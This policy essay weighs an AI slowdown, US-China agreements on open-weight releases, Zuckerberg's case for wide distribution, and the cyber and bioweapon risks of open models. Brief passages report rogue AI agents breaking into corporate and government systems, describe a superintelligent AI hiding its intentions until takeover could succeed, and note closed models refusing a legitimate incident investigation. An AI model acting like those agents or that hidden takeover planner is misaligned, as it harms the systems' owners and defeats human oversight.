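The leaders' margin over C limits how long they can slow down. Let L be C's lag, measured in months of progress at the leaders' old speed. During the slowdown, the leaders move at a fraction f of that speed and C moves at a fraction v. C catches up after

T = L / (v − f)

If C is no faster than the leaders, it never does. The table uses lags of four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's estimate for cyber skills.

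| Leaders' speed (f) | C's speed (v) | Months until C catches up, lag of 4 | Months until C catches up, lag of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Never |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but it doesn't necessarily gain more time for safety work. Because the leaders still make some progress, the time gained is T × (1 − f), which always equals L if C continues at full speed. With a lag of four months, for example, the leaders could stop for four months or go at half speed for eight, and either would delay their next level of capability by four months.

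Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". If the leaders stopped completely for a year, C could move at no more than a third of its old speed without catching up if it started four months behind, or 58% if it started seven months behind. For a two-year stop, those limits halve. He also wants to preserve the American lead, which shortens the possible stop. If C is six months behind and continues at its old speed, leaders who insist on staying three months ahead can stop for only three months.

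The true margin may be larger, because these lags leave out the leaders' unreleased models. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of American computing power and was therefore two years behind. A two-year lag would let the leaders stop for two years even if C continued at full speed. But evaluators have found the best open models less than a year behind in performance, so his figure probably reflects the gap in computing power better than the gap between models.

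C might also slow down if it relies on distilling the leaders' models, because it will have nothing better to copy once it has caught up with the models they sell. Tighter controls on chips and remote computing would also reduce v. That is one reason to combine a slowdown with export controls, as Amodei proposes, although the controls may make China less willing to join.

### What the United States and China could agree on

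The two governments have agreed that humans must control decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, AsiaOne reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

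The incident channel could affect open releases directly. If Chinese officials expect to learn about new dangers from American experience, they need to hear about American incidents promptly. A warning that an ability had proved dangerous could persuade them to hold back a model that was about to gain it.

An agreed safety test would go further. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says this would work only if China took part, and thinks China might, because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US and Chinese governments use their dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

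China has less reason than the United States to accept a general slowdown. If only the Americans stop, China catches up within months, but if both stop, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Soviet leaders had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. To agree, Chinese leaders would have to fear the technology more than they mind being second, or get something in return, such as access to chips.

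A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would be easier to verify than a limit on training. Anyone can see whether a company has posted a model, but checking how fast a laboratory is progressing requires inspectors or close monitoring of its chips. The two governments might therefore agree to stop open releases long before they agreed to slow development, and the race to build closed models would continue.

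### If both governments stop open releases

A joint ban would give an exclusive advantage to the American laboratories with the best closed models, the leading Chinese developers, and the two governments, which could demand access to both groups' work. Everyone else would depend on hosted services that either government could cut off. People could still adapt older open models, but those would soon fall behind. Lawfare reported that in June, Rio de Janeiro's city government adapted Alibaba's Qwen to build its own model.

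In theory, this would make the release threat effective again. In the earlier example, open models from other developers made A's threat useless once the rest of the world's capability passed about 66% of A's. Suppose the rest are at 90%, all depend on published models, and new releases stop. If the leaders' capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for time horizons, the rest fall below 66% in less than two months. A release by A would then make a large difference again, but A would no longer be allowed to carry it out.

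A could still break the law and publish. After B jumps to 120 in that example, A has a share of 0.31 if it publishes and nothing if it doesn't, so it publishes only if it would lose less than 0.31 from the penalty. The executives who make the decision would weigh their own prison sentences against their company's market position. The threat deters B only if a release is almost certain, so B would have little reason to fear these executives.

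A leak would remain possible, and a ban might make one more likely. An employee who feared that two governments and a few companies were gaining too much power would have a motive much like Theodore Hall's. But a secret leak, like his, would not deter a rival.

The governments themselves could still threaten a release. If China suspected the United States of breaking the agreement, it could threaten to let its developers publish again. The threat would be fairly credible, because Chinese developers published their models for commercial reasons before any ban and would lose little by resuming. China could also repeat the threat with each new model. But a release would bring other countries only up to China's level, so if China were six months behind the United States, they would be too.

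## Wide distribution as a balance of power

A joint ban on open releases would leave the strongest models with a few companies and two governments. Some people think that would be the most dangerous arrangement. They want as many people as possible to have strong AI, so that they can keep each other in check. Nobody has to threaten a release for this to work, because safety is supposed to come from wide distribution itself.

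### Zuckerberg's essay

Mark Zuckerberg made this case on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people want different things, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, however well its developer built it. He would rather give each person an AI agent that pursues that person's goals and rely on a balance of power among them.

Much of the argument rests on thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better lawyers. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, they would use them to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

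The comparison works better for lawyers than for hackers, because a court identifies both sides and enforces its judgment, while a hacker can attack anonymously and ignore any rules. Even in court, a rich litigant could still buy more legal work than a poor one, because Meta plans to offer a free version of its agents and auction extra computing power. The gap between them might be smaller than it is today.

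Zuckerberg thinks the worst danger is that leading laboratories will train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He doesn't accept safety as a justification, because nobody else would have a system strong enough to check theirs. The earlier example raises the same worry, when B secretly jumps to 150 and A finds out too late. Most of what Zuckerberg promises, though, is a hosted service, which is only a partial remedy because its developer can withdraw it or hold back a stronger version. He has promised to publish only some of Meta's models, and the company has kept its best one closed.

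He doesn't want everyone to have the same models at the same time, either. Laboratories would give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems early, and export controls on chips would continue to slow foreign laboratories. Both measures may be sensible, but they would keep the government and American companies ahead of everyone else.

Zuckerberg's argument is weak where it treats wide use of agents as proof that companies have solved alignment, which he defines as making an agent share its user's goals. He reasons that billions of people wouldn't use agents they don't trust, but people can trust a system that later fails them.

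### The industry letter and who signed it

On July 24, more than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the launch of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

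Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Fireworks and Together AI host models that others have published. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers. OpenAI also signed, although its best models are closed.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replies that the safety tests he wants would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The exemption would protect small developers, but not a company like Moonshot that publishes models near the frontier.

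### Finding flaws and fixing them

If attackers and defenders have the same model, both can find the same flaws in software. Defenders have an advantage because one fix protects everyone who installs it. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, finding and fixing them should eventually leave very few. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

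Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and its owner has a 99% chance of fixing each one in time. If these chances are independent, the owner has only a 37% chance of fixing them all.

Fixes also take time to reach users, and better AI doesn't necessarily shorten that time. Suppose users install a fix 14 days after its publication. If attackers need 30 days to study the fix and work out how to exploit the flaw, everyone who updates is safe. If AI cuts those 30 days to one, users are exposed for 13 days, even though the defenders have the same AI. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on this kind of gap.

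In Britain, better searching for software flaws has not yet reduced attacks. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

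Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses were new. The agency's examples included a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which AI can find in minutes. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw, so for many victims, applying known remedies mattered more than having a stronger model.

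The attackers were using software that directs AI models through a break-in. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters" while the models do the work. These programs are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be harder to detect. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

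### How much of this depends on open models

Nobody has published the share of these attacks that used open-weight models. The NCSC said the attackers' programs were cheap to run because they could use "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models, but it didn't say how common each was. If most attackers could switch to resellers, restricting open weights would achieve little.

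Reports from the summer are similarly limited, because DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service and the reports don't establish that attackers needed the weights. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software.

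The best-documented defensive use of an open model is still Hugging Face's. It used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because closed models had refused to help. Zuckerberg cites the company as an example of using open models to patch vulnerabilities, though its known use of GLM-5.2 was for the investigation. The case supports the signatories' claim that defenders need capable models that won't refuse them. It is weaker evidence that weights should be published, since closed developers could give vetted defenders a less restricted version, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.

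The advantage may soon shift again. On December 1, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. If both models are closed and open models remain six to seven months behind, anyone could have this ability by the middle of 2027. Defenders with early access to the closed models would have until then to prepare.

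### Where no patch exists

A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day. The nearest equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine, which people have to test, manufacture and give to one patient at a time.

Amodei wrote in July, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, that he fears strong models will let attackers quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. If both sides have the same model, both can design faster, but the defender's physical work is still slower than the attacker's.

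Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons separately from hacking. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because it pays less than cyberattacks. He would control the production of dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments.

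Whether that would work depends mainly on what an attacker needs. If a biological weapon requires scarce materials or equipment, governments can restrict them regardless of which models people have. If Amodei is right that ordinary materials would be enough, these controls would fail, and society would have to rely on slow medical defences.

Zuckerberg also says that people should adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge. A developer can do that with a hosted model, but not with weights that people have already downloaded.

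### People whom threats don't deter

Wide access to strong AI could prevent attacks either by making them fail or by making attackers fear retaliation. Fear works only if the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do to the attacker exceeds the gain from attacking (p × C > G), and for some people this condition never holds. An anonymous attacker expects a very low p. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making even Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. For someone willing to die, C may be close to zero.

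Threats also do little to prevent carelessness, because a careless person never decides to attack. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. The break-ins happened even though all four companies had a great deal to lose.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this limit in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so they rely on nonproliferation against terrorists. Wide distribution would make nonproliferation impossible.

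In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that a balance of power among so many people would be stable. Strategists spent careers looking for a stable nuclear balance between two main players, and Wroe wishes Zuckerberg "good luck with 8.3 billion". If the fear of punishment deterred all but one person in a million, 8,300 people would still be undeterred. Wroe adds that even if a stable balance exists, the world might have to go through a period of "carnage" to reach it.

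The best reply is that a balance of power doesn't have to deter everyone. Every country has people whom the law doesn't deter, but each can do only limited harm and the police are stronger. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will likewise have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. This is a reasonable answer for hacking, since more computing power allows more searching for vulnerabilities. But it depends on defenders having more power than attackers, rather than on everyone having equal power.

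The size of the harm therefore matters more than the number of people who can cause it. A society can survive 8,300 hackers if each one causes a million dollars of damage, but not if even a few of them can start a pandemic. Wroe finds it telling that Zuckerberg exempted biology from his strategy. "Exempted" is a little strong, because Zuckerberg still wants people to have scientific capabilities. But to prevent biological harm, he relies mainly on controlling physical materials rather than on a balance among the people who hold the models.

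### Terrorists and other armed groups

Terrorists are already using AI. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, said in interviews that they had begun using it years ago. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

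Closing a model does not reliably prevent terrorists from using it. Juelich notes that on November 18 the US Government Accountability Office reported getting viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five AI models failed a separate test by Tech Against Terrorism. This weakens the case for restricting only open models, though a closed developer can improve its safeguards after such a test.

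Juelich also worked with Stephen Casper and others on *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center with nine testable predictions about how the first such attack might happen. Casper told Pazzanese that the researchers count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. They expect the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. That prediction covers so many models that it provides little evidence about whether open ones are more dangerous.

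In August 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a project on how malicious groups could obtain AI and whether existing arms control could help prevent it (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). In November 2026 it published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which finds that the risk from such groups is growing and that policy has not kept pace with innovation.

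### Testing models before release

Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its argument that open models increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejects its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He would settle the question with the pre-release tests he wants for both open and closed models.

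Even with equal testing, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning. A closed model, however, can be judged with its safeguards in place.

Tests are better at revealing dangers than at showing that a model is safe, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Even after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If regulators demanded that level of confidence, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on open models near the frontier.

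Amodei thinks new training methods may make open models safer. But he praises only open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei's position is consistent, but it may allow fewer open models than his rejection of a ban suggests.

### Waiting for a first disaster

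Alexander doubts open weights will last, but he wouldn't put effort into banning them now. He values them as the only kind of AI that users can truly own. He also thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact after they happen, so if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. If defenders coped with the attacks, everyone would keep the benefits.

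Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most people who attempt them are bad at it, and the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of incidents not carried out by states is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments before a large one becomes possible.

The best objection, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt a small attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every 3.6 months, as time horizons on software tasks do, it would take about 32 months. If there were one serious attempt a year on average, the chance of none in that period would be about 7%.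 With one every five years, it would be 58%.

A ban would also come too late for models already in circulation. If a government took a year to pass one after the first attack, developers could by then have published models about ten times as helpful to attackers, assuming the same rate of growth. There is no evidence that biological attacks will improve at this rate, but any fast rate causes the same problem.

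Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention. The autumn's attacks, an early test of that claim, have alarmed security agencies, but the United States still has no general rule on publishing weights, possibly because the damage has not yet been large enough.

He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI. Such a system would try to hide its intentions until it could succeed, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on models that could help people make biological and similar weapons, also treats takeover as the greater worry.

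### If one system improves itself

Zuckerberg admits that self-improving AI could break the balance of power. A system that improved its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on about 1% of the world's computers.

His remedy is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at around the same time, and for companies committed to serving individuals to build enough data centres that people direct most of the world's AI. He also says that a laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will inevitably fall behind. The remedy therefore requires the companies to race each other towards self-improvement, which could itself break the balance of power.

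Owning most of the world's computers would not by itself be enough to balance a self-improving system. If that system had 10% of the world's computing power and used it a hundred times as efficiently, everyone else combined would have only about 8% of the effective total. They would need to discover or copy the same improvements quickly. Zuckerberg says competitors copy innovations within months, but the system might improve faster than they could copy it. Publishing the improved model would give others some of its efficiency, but the laboratory that owned it would be far ahead and so would have the least reason to publish.
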